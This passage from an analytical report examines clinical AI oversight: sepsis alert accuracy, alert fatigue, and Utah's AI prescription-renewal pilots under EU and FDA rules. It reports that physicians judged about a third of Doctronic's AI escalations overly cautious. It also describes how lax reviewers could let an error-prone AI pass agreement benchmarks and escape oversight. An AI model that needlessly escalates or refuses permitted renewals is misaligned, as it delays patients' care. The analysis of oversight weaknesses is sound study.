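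To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or get far too many alerts. The 60% figure also overstates the model's performance, because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to give reliable scores in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of the total in advance.

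By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. A doctor who checks every alert can't make up for a hospital's choice of model.

### Why most alerts are false

The new model did best at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. After the exclusions, 1.8% of encounters there involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 60% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly stayed silent in 96% of the others (its specificity). For 10,000 encounters, these rates give:

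| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 108 | 393 | 501 |
| No alert | 72 | 9,427 | 9,499 |
| Total | 180 | 9,820 | 10,000 |

Only 108 of the 501 alerts are true, or about 22%. (Wong and colleagues report 20%, and rounding in the specificity accounts for the difference.) If *p* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alerts that are true is

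*s·p* / (*s·p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

Most alerts are false because 4% of the many patients without sepsis is more people than 60% of the few who have it. If 18% of patients had sepsis, the same model's alerts would be right 77% of the time. With sepsis as rare as it is at MetroHealth, the specificity would have to reach about 98.9% for half of the alerts to be true.

The table counts each encounter once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A nurse who sees a high score mainly wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. At MetroHealth, staff would have to evaluate 43 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours. The figure ranged from 24 to 69 across the four sites. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Wong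 and colleagues suggest that team huddles or a bedside check by a nurse could help separate true alerts from false ones.

### Did quick confirmation save patients?

The most favourable evidence on sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm it if they suspect sepsis. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of 590,736 patients whom TREWS monitored at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative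 reduction as 18.7%.

These results don't prove that confirmation saved lives, because patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have differed in other ways. Freethink gives the example of a small or overwhelmed care team, which might take longer to open the alert and also provide worse care.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients arrive on calm shifts, where 12% die, and another 1,000 arrive on overloaded shifts, where 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on calm shifts and 30% on overloaded ones. Assume that confirming an alert makes no difference to the patient. Of the 1,100 patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly, 156 die (14.2%). Of the other 900, 164 die (18.2%). Quick confirmation appears to reduce mortality by four percentage points, but the whole difference comes from how busy the shifts were.

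Adams told Freethink that the researchers had tried to control for as many such factors as possible. But hospital records capture a patient's blood pressure much better than how overworked the ward's staff were that night. The comparison could instead understate the benefit if staff confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look sickest. TREWS had flagged every patient in the comparison, so the results can't show how they would have done at a hospital without the system.

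Randomised trials avoid most of these problems, but so far they mainly show faster treatment. In one trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a warning flag in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without the alert. The trial can't show whether the flag would have worked without the pharmacist, who had one specific job when the message arrived. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes.

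In the 2026 review, the sepsis studies that reported lower mortality were not randomised. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies had measured real-world clinical outcomes. Wong and colleagues' evaluation of the new Epic model was not designed to measure deaths, so we know a good deal about how accurately the model predicts sepsis but very little about whether its alerts help patients survive.

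### What a high override rate can mean

Clinicians who get many irrelevant alerts may start to dismiss them without proper thought, which is called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much work and too many alerts to sort through. In desensitisation, they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital might relieve overload by cutting the total number of alerts, and desensitisation by repeating the same alert less often.

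In a survey of British nurses, those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a larger loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those on the busiest wards probably had other reasons to be tired.

A high override rate can result from careful review as well as from alert fatigue, though studies often treat it as evidence of fatigue. Given the MetroHealth figures, a perfect clinician would dismiss all 393 false alerts and none of the true ones, for an override rate of 78%. A clinician who dismissed 78% of alerts at random, without reading them, would have the same rate but would dismiss the alerts for about 85 of the 108 patients with sepsis. The hospital should improve the alert in the first case and find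 out why the clinician isn't reading it in the second. To tell which problem it has, it must check which alerts clinicians dismissed and what happened to those patients.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one review had a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy.

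Ray and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which clinicians inappropriately overrode drug interaction alerts more often than other types, although other types had higher override rates overall. If alerts in general had worn the clinicians out, we would expect them to dismiss all types at similar rates. Perhaps they underestimated the danger of drug interactions, or the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing the severity more clearly would probably help more than showing fewer alerts, which could hide some dangerous interactions.

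Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other causes. This measure is much better than counting overrides, but nobody has validated it yet. It also requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in. Staff who have spent years dismissing one sepsis alert may ignore its replacement from the first day, and their rate of appropriate responses would then be low without ever falling. Somebody also has to judge whether responses were appropriate, as experts did for 1,000 red alerts in the Kenyan trial, which takes far more work than reading override rates from a log.

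### Who keeps checking after launch?

A doctor on the ward can dismiss a false alert but can't easily tell that the hospital has set the alert threshold too low, or that the model has become less accurate since last year. Baydili and colleagues point out that a model's behavior can change without anyone modifying it, because the patients, clinical practice or input data have changed. They want hospitals to keep tracking missing data, override rates and accuracy, including accuracy in subgroups of patients. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic Sepsis Model as one of several cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which hospitals and developers haven't clearly settled who must validate, monitor and correct a system.

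Hospitals can't assume someone else has tested whether a tool helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found published evaluations of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for only three of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025.

Checking a system also becomes harder once staff rely on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both Epic models with the alerts hidden, so that neither could influence care, but they couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts.

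*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal way for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism. The finding is plausible but needs confirmation.

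Yesil also concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which doesn't follow from a gap in publications. A paper about developing a model may say little about what happened after launch. Evans (2026) notes that reporting guidelines for this kind of research have limitations in how they cover health professionals' involvement, so authors may never have been prompted to describe it. Hospitals may also organise oversight separately from any one model. Programmes to reduce alerts often have standing committees, according to *A Discount Approach to Reducing Nursing Alert Burden*, and such a committee could supervise a sepsis alert without being mentioned in a paper about it.

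Twelve studies is also a very small sample. By the convention applied to the Boston chats, finding no mechanism described in 12 papers is compatible with up to 22% of such papers describing one. If authors mention an existing mechanism only a quarter of the time, as many as 88% of the deployments could have had one.

Other hospitals can't learn from these papers how to organise oversight, and nobody can judge from them whether it catches problems. To check whether a hospital's oversight works, an inspector could ask who is responsible, when they last reviewed the system, and which threshold or alert they changed as a result. *Special Issue on CDS Failures* gives an example of the last kind of evidence, in which measuring alert burden revealed an ineffective alert that the hospital could retire.

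### What clinicians want to see

Agents that carry out a series of actions will need more supervision than an alert does. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* is based on video interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The participants were volunteers from university hospitals, other hospitals and outpatient care, and each heard a standard description of agentic AI before the questions began. Few had anything comparable on their wards, so most were predicting how such systems would affect their work.

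One nurse wanted to know what the system had done and where it had changed something, especially if the change affected a patient. A physician needed to understand why it acted, and another nurse also wanted to know what they could do if they disagreed. Participants asked for a record they could inspect afterwards and for clear limits on what the system may do without approval.

The researchers' list of what a supervisor may need to know (current state, actions taken, next steps and what would make the system stop) goes further than these requests. The quoted participants asked most directly for the actions taken and a way to intervene, and the rest of the list is mainly the researchers' own reasoning. The longer list seems right for agents that act in sequence, because a doctor who wants to stop a treatment agent needs to know which order it is about to release, whereas a sepsis alert has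 no next step of its own.

The participants expected this supervision to be work in itself. "You are never fully 'done' anymore", one nurse said, because the system would keep running after they had finished their own tasks. Several others feared that constant monitoring would break up their attention when agents were active in multiple workflows at once.

The same nurse worried that people would stop questioning a system because it usually works. Sepsis alerts are usually wrong, so staff may start to dismiss them. A hospital that uses both alerts and agents will be asking its staff to keep taking the alerts seriously and to keep questioning the agents.

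### When agents act on one another's alerts

Nobody seems to have measured what happens in a working hospital when several monitoring and treatment agents respond to one another, so the likely effects must be inferred from single tools.

A false alert that goes only to a nurse takes a few minutes of their time. Suppose a treatment agent responded to each of the 501 alerts in the MetroHealth example by drafting orders for antibiotics, fluids and a blood test. Clinicians would then have about 1,500 drafts to review, nearly 1,200 of them based on false alarms. If the agent could also release some orders itself, the patient's care could change even if the clinician ignored the alert.

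Agents could also reinforce each other's mistakes. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a monitoring agent did the same, a treatment agent's antibiotic order could raise the patient's sepsis score, and the higher score could prompt further treatment. The doctor would see a high score, an antibiotic order and a request for fluids, which look like three separate signs of sepsis but all come from one alert.

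Ruth could be caught in such a loop. If she bled after the heparin, her blood pressure would fall and her heart rate would rise, as also happens in sepsis. A sepsis agent might raise an alert, and a treatment agent might draft orders for antibiotics and fluids. Her doctor would then have a second wrong diagnosis to consider and orders ready to sign, while the tear in her aorta was still undiagnosed.

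The hospital's statistics could hide the problem. The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and an infection counts as suspected if the patient had a culture taken and received antibiotics. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They found no significant change in sepsis rates at their sites, so this effect was probably small there. But if an agent ordered both after every alert, many patients with organ dysfunction from another cause would meet the definition, and the model's measured accuracy would rise even if its predictions were no better.

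Some researchers have tested filters that use a clinician's past responses to learn which alerts to suppress. If the clinician was dismissing alerts without reading them, such a filter could learn to hide true alerts. The override rate would fall, and the hospital might conclude it had solved its alert problem.

Another agent could help filter out false alerts if it brought in new evidence, for example by asking a nurse to examine the patient. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and removes 80% of the false ones. Of the 501 alerts, 97 true and 79 false ones would remain, so more than half would be correct, but the system would miss 11 more patients with sepsis. An agent that only reread the data behind the original score would probably agree with most of the alerts, including the false ones.

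Clinicians would also need to trace each order back to the alert that started it. When a nurse examines a patient and rejects a sepsis alert, the system should withdraw every unsigned order that depends on the alert and tell the nurse which actions it has already carried out. Otherwise, the nurse may wrongly believe that rejecting the alert stopped everything it triggered.

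## Prescribing pilots that reduce doctors' review in stages

Two pilots in the US state of Utah plan to reduce doctors' review as evidence grows that the AI performs well. With sepsis alerts, by contrast, the nurse's role stays the same over time. One company, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and another, Nolla Health, uses it to issue new ones for acne. At first, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. Later, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and eventually only a sample. On Liu and Liu's scale, each pilot starts at A2 and crosses the delegation boundary into A3 when prior approval ends.

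US law doesn't ordinarily allow this. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements that prevented it, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The state then uses the results to decide whether the rule should change.

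### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah announced the first pilot in January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms, and despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's attached proposal describes a multi-agent system, so the pilot is a rare example of such a system handling real prescriptions.

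To renew a drug, a patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the details with Surescripts, a database of filled prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and how well it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new symptoms and recent laboratory tests. If guidelines support a renewal, it can order another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of refills.

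The system must escalate a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a newer prescription with a different dose, signs of a complication, or clinical complexity above its thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an order came from an AI and can also escalate it.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also lists painkillers as excluded, but the agreement's drug list includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so "painkillers" presumably means opioids and similar drugs. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding.

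### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per drug group

Sources differ on how long prior approval lasts. The signed agreement required review for the first 250 patients in total, whatever they were taking. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* and MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* both describe a much larger requirement, with human review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

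The state has since changed the rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, while each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must also approve the move. (A patient with three drugs counts once under the signed agreement and three times under this description of the old rule.)

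Physicians are much more likely to find problems with less common drugs under the new rule. If blood thinners made up 4% of renewals, the old rule would have had physicians check only about ten blood thinner prescriptions among the first 250 of all kinds, while the new one requires them to check 250 for blood thinners alone. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, and if those are the groups, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before prior approval ends for every group.

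### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example when a patient needed new laboratory work.

The data sheet gives two figures for physicians' agreement with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. In 91% of these cases, the first physician found renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed that more information was needed. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found renewal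 appropriate.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second physician reviewed only the recommendations the first had objected to. In six of every 100 recommendations, the first physician objected and the second did not. If the two physicians were interchangeable, a second review of the 91 recommendations the first endorsed would have produced about six more objections, leaving about 85 that both endorsed. The physicians would have agreed with each other in about 88 cases, counting the three where both objected. This roughly fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. For a clinic where one physician reviews each case, 91% is the more relevant figure.

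Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31%, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no rush to reduce it.

All of these judgements came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists no serious safety incidents and rates the risk in the cases reviewers disputed as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

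The state has begun an independent review of the data but does not appear to have published the results as of early December 2026. Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Its 12-month term ended in October, and the state doesn't seem to have announced whether it extended the pilot or let any drug group advance.

### Access and missed medication

Supporters argue that slow prescription renewals already harm patients. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient may wait weeks or months for a first appointment with a new doctor, while a refill through the AI takes minutes and costs $4. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US and costs the health system $100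 billion.

Those totals cover every reason for missing medication, including forgetting it, disliking its side effects and being unable to afford it. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription, but counts the drug's price among them. Faster renewals can therefore prevent only some of this harm. The state acknowledges on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefits yet, although patients and pharmacists have described benefits such as round-the-clock service in several languages.

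In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Members at the May meeting ratified the letter unanimously, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

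The state replied a day after the letter, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot, saying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which a physician will review refills after the pharmacy has the order or not at all. The state and the Board have since set up a joint working group.

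Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a different drawback. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. The limit on refills between visits preserves some of these appointments, but a patient who can renew in minutes has less reason to come in early.

### Patients' missing records

Doctronic's system sees a record of the drugs a patient has collected, but not necessarily the prescribing doctor's notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what this record can miss, including kidney and liver tests, blood pressure trends, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, and a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. Patients can report some of this, but the Board's chair noted that they may omit things, on purpose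 or not. The system also can't see how patients look and behave in a text conversation.

The office considered three options:

- **A:** require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's health record or, if the patient prefers, hold a free telehealth appointment
- **B:** recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines
- **C:** leave the pilot as it was

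It recommended B, arguing mainly that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records. Telehealth companies refill drugs for patients they have never met, busy clinics approve requests from a queue, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. The office admits that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because missing records matter most in long-term illness.

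The office also argues that mandatory records would add little safety, since the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is the weakest part of the memorandum, because the office's own examples of useful records are kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and psychiatric diagnoses for certain antidepressants, and all of these drugs are on the list. The access argument against option A is also weaker than it looks. The office estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but most of them could still have used the service by accepting the free appointment.

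The office proposed something close to option A for the most dangerous drugs. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer any positive answer to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, the patient would see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, would also require a recent blood test. The state has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. These conditions seem more useful than a general recommendation that patients can decline, because they require specific evidence for drugs with which a mistake could be fatal.

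### New prescriptions for acne

Renewals start from a doctor's decision, but Nolla's AI makes the diagnosis and chooses the first drug itself. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026) reports that the company announced the pilot in October with a three-stage rollout. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

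The stages in Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, are shorter than Doctronic's:

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription beforehand | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
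| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

The state's FAQ has somewhat different rules for such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a company must show at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across "hundreds of cases", which seems to require more than 100 patients. The last stage requires a monthly sample of at least 10%.

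Nolla's shorter stages are defensible because a wrong acne cream usually does little harm and the patient can stop using it. If 100 patients are treated without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, which might be tolerable for skin irritation but not for bleeding. The more dangerous mistakes would be errors or gaps in the AI's information about the patient, such as an unrecorded pregnancy.

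### Why agreement is a weak test

Both pilots rely on agreement between physicians and the AI as evidence that it is safe to reduce review. But, as with Ruth's heparin order, a physician who sees only what the AI gathered can share its mistake. Suppose Ruth had renewed her blood pressure tablets through such a service in the year before her chest pain. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so she could truthfully have reported feeling well. The AI would have recommended renewal, and the reviewing physician would have agreed. If nobody measured her blood pressure, it could have been dangerously high all year, raising her risk of a tear in the aorta. The pharmacist, unlike Doctronic's AI, can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril (comment in Drug Topics, 2026).

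The pilot will track outcomes such as safety and whether patients take their medication, but according to the state's status page, most outcome measures are due in later phases, once the state has more evidence of safety. The decision to end prior approval will therefore rest mainly on agreement. Outcomes take longer to measure and serious harm from refills is probably rare, so the state has to rely on agreement to some extent early on. But it could at least compare blood pressure and hospital visits among Doctronic's first patients with those of similar patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way.

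Agreement also depends on how carefully physicians review the prescriptions. Suppose they never object to a correct prescription but notice only 35% of wrong ones, about the rate at which physicians caught CORA's errors. An AI that is wrong in 14% of cases would then show 95% agreement and meet the standard in the FAQ. If the physicians noticed every error, the same AI would show 86% agreement and fail. A company that employs its own reviewers would therefore advance faster if they were careless. Doctronic's physicians objected to 9% of recommendations, so they were not approving everything automatically, but nobody has measured how many errors they would miss. The state could measure this by adding some prescriptions with known errors to the review queue, at a point when they cannot yet reach a pharmacy.

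The required level of agreement also varies between pilots. Doctronic's signed agreement lists this level among its benchmarks but sets no number. For Legion Health, which runs another refill pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic would miss the 98% target with either 91% or 97%. Under the 95% rule for pilots like Nolla's, it would fail with 91% and pass with 97%, so the state needs to define whose agreement counts before a benchmark is of much use.

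### What a sample can miss

If a share *e* of prescriptions is wrong and a doctor reviews *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

| Prescriptions reviewed | 0.1% wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, a sample of 20 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. A doctor who notices only 35% of errors would have about a 7% chance of finding one.

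A percentage such as Doctronic's 5–10% can therefore produce very different numbers of reviewed cases. A 5% sample is 20 cases at 400 renewals a month and 1,000 cases at 20,000. At the same 1% error rate, the larger sample would contain about ten errors, which would allow a fair estimate of that rate. But about 190 other patients would have received wrong prescriptions that month without any review.

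Random samples also contain few of the rarer drugs. If blood thinners are 4% of renewals, a random sample of 100 has about four. Doctronic's list includes both blood thinners and vitamins. It would make sense to keep reviewing every blood thinner refill and sample only a small share of vitamin refills. Doctronic's plan also includes a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but that leaves out cases the AI should have escalated and didn't.

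### When should full review return?

The FAQ requires pilots like Nolla's to return to having doctors review every prescription after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach. The company must report any of these within 24 hours. Doctronic's agreement, as signed, has no automatic trigger for returning to full review, although the state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

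A severe adverse event reveals a problem only after a patient has been harmed, and Doctronic may never hear of it. Its agreement requires it to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A hospital that treats a patient for a bleed isn't a party to the agreement and may not know that an AI renewed the drug.

Errors in the sample could trigger a return to full review sooner. Suppose full review resumed whenever a monthly sample of 100 contained two or more wrong prescriptions, and reviewers noticed every error. A system that was wrong 5% of the time would have a 96% chance of returning to full review in its first month. At 1%, the chance would be 26% in any one month and 84% within six months. A system that was wrong only 0.2% of the time would still have about a 10% chance of a needless return to full review within six months. That risk seems acceptable for acne creams and refills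 of ordinary tablets, but for blood thinners a single dangerous error should be enough to bring back full review.

Changes to the system should count as triggers too. In TechTarget's report, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The agreements offer some protection. Doctronic can't renew a drug outside its approved list, and under Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), every party must sign any amendment to Nolla's plan. But a new version of the software could behave differently while doing the same approved task. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs later, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after the results on overcaution, the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

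If Doctronic does this, the earlier reviews will apply to a system no longer in use, and physicians should go back to approving orders before they go out, at least for the drugs affected. The company wouldn't have to start over. It could run the new version on old cases and have physicians review every case in which the decision changed. That would show whether the new version escalates too little, but not whether it asks patients worse questions, so physicians would still need to check some new interviews before the orders went out.

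## Who answers for an action an agent proposed

When a doctor approves every prescription, a patient who is harmed can at least name someone who agreed to it. Once Utah stops requiring that approval for a group of drugs, the patient has to find someone else to hold responsible. Laws, regulators' guidance and professional statements show who is expected to supervise a clinical agent and who is liable when supervision fails, but not whether the supervisor can do the job.

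### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains the most explicit legal duty. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

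Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, the two articles clearly cover knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. They don't cover time, unless "support" includes it. A hospital could train Ruth's doctor, give them full authority over the heparin order, and still leave them only 45 seconds to review it.

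Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. The word "effectively" might still be read to require developers to show that overseers catch errors. The article requires a second person to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't require a second person to check a heparin dose proposed by an AI agent.

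These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act treats medical software as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is the case for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The duties were due to start for such products on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 August 2028. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage and has an agreed start date of 2 December 2027. That list could cover Ruth's intake agent, which rates urgency.

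Article 14 might never apply directly to most medical AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, and regulating their AI through medical device law instead. If legislators accept this, the oversight duty will depend on what they write into that law.

### The FDA's test of independent review

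Under US law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check software can exempt it from regulation. Since 2016, some clinical decision support has not counted as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before sale. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, but must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must make recommendations to a health professional rather than a patient, and must let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

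The FDA explains this test in guidance it revised in January 2026. It asks developers to describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its logic works and how they validated it. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, since the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

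Software that fails the test must meet the rules for devices. If it passes, it may reach patients without any regulator testing it, and the doctor's review takes the regulator's place. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that no national policy or governance structure guides the development and adoption of AI that isn't a device.

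On a plausible reading of the guidance, Ruth's agents would come out like this:

| Agent | Exempt from FDA review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Possibly, if it only writes a summary for the doctor | Advice to Ruth herself would not qualify |
| Diagnosis | Doubtful | The doctor needs the transcript to review the basis, and chest pain leaves little time |
| Treatment | Probably not | An order ready for release in an emergency invites the doctor to rely on it |
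| Monitoring | No | It analyses signals such as heart rhythm |

A chain of agents makes the last condition harder to meet, because the basis for one agent's recommendation is usually another agent's output. A doctor hasn't independently reviewed the heparin order until they have checked it against Ruth's own words. A developer could also present each agent as a separate product with its own intended use. Each agent might then look reviewable, even though the doctor still couldn't retrace the whole chain.

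To meet the test in substance, a chain of agents would have to link every finding it relied on to the patient's words or the original result, and list the questions nobody asked. The developer would need to validate the agents together, and the doctor would need time to check the findings. If a recommendation rests on twelve findings and each takes 20 seconds to check, the review takes four minutes. That seems feasible for a short chain that prepares an outpatient visit, but much less feasible in Ruth's emergency department.

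Even then, the FDA's condition concerns whether the software is intended to make review possible, and doctors may still fail at that review. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, most physicians gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. A product could meet the condition and still produce the same result.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that don't reflect a product's actual risk.

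### What the doctors' association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework for agentic AI in October 2026. According to Vaidya's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026), its main principle is that agents must have supporting evidence and sustained good performance before they take on clinical functions. Four guiding questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Like Liu and Liu's scale, the framework ties permission to the task instead of approving an agent as a whole.

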